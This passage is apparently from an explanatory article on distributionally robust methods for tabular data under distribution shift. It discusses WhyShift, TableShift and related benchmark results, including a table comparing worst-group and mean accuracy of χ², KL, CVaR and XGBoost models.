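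A robust method can allow for a changed relationship, but it can't identify in advance which relationship will change. Someone predicting incomes in Puerto Rico from Californian data needs protection against lower pay for the same education and working hours. A neighbourhood wide enough to include that change also includes many that never happen, and training against all of them makes the model less accurate.

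Better data can help much more. When XGBoost was trained in California and tested in Puerto Rico, its accuracy in predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 fell from 81.7% to 71.4%. Liu and colleagues then added how well the person speaks English as a feature, and accuracy was 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico. Most of the apparent change in the relationship between the features and income was due to the missing feature. They chose this example to make the point, so it does not show how often adding a single feature would be enough. They also found that a small amount of validation data from the new place was very useful for choosing between models.

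Only one of the seven main WhyShift tests involves time. A model trained on public health insurance data from 2010 lost 6.4 percentage points of accuracy in 2017, and only 13% of this fall came from a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. The models that did best on the 2010 data also tended to do best in 2017, with an R² of 0.75 between the two accuracies, compared with 0.19 in the test from California to Puerto Rico. This result comes from one pair of years, but if it is typical of changes over a few years, choosing a model by its accuracy on recent data is a reasonable strategy.

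### Which neighbourhoods the benchmarks tested

The benchmark results apply mainly to neighbourhoods that reweight the training data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compares 19 methods. The robust methods among them use CVaR, groups within the data, or the χ² divergence (the average squared relative change in each point's weight), and none uses a Wasserstein ball.

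*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) covers a wider range of neighbourhoods, based on KL, χ², CVaR, the Wasserstein distance, and a combination of Wasserstein and KL. But it tried only 17 combinations of settings for the Wasserstein method, compared with 138 each for KL and χ², 150 for the combined method and 200 for CVaR. If results depend as much on tuning as the WhyShift study suggests, this put the Wasserstein method at a disadvantage. The Wasserstein method also used a linear classifier, for which Wasserstein training is often close to training with a standard penalty, while the CVaR method used a neural network.

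The choice among reweighting neighbourhoods can matter a great deal on a single data set. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares three of them on five public data sets. The tests cover changes in the mix of groups, not changes over time, and none of the methods in the table is given group labels. The first six columns give each method's accuracy on its worst group, and the last gives its mean accuracy, averaged over the data sets.

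| Method | Adult | Bank | Default | Shoppers | Taxi | Average, worst group | Average, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 45.3% | 42.0% | 28.5% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 44.7% | 72.1% |
| XGBoost | 52.6% | 33.9% | 30.7% | 55.4% | 57.6% | 46.0% | 72.9% |
| CVaR | 49.0% | 38.7% | 34.6% | 51.3% | 54.5% | 45.6% | 69.1% |
| χ² | 50.1% | 40.0% | 34.2% | 52.4% | 62.4% | 47.8% | 70.0% |
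| KL | 49.2% | 39.9% | 19.4% | 59.7% | 47.9% | 43.2% | 69.0% |

Training with the χ² neighbourhood raised accuracy on the worst group by an average of 3.2 percentage points over the ordinary neural network and lowered mean accuracy by 2.1. It helped on four of the five data sets. Results with KL varied much more: accuracy rose by nearly 10 points on Shoppers but fell by more than 9 on both Default and Taxi. On Bank, all three robust methods did worse than the ordinary network, but by less than the 4.2-point spread reported for that network's result.

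XGBoost, with no robust training, beat the CVaR and KL methods on both mean and worst-group accuracy. The χ² method was 1.8 points more accurate than XGBoost on the worst group, but its mean accuracy was 2.9 points lower. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more a mistake in the worst group matters than a mistake elsewhere. On average, every method got fewer than half of the worst group's cases right.
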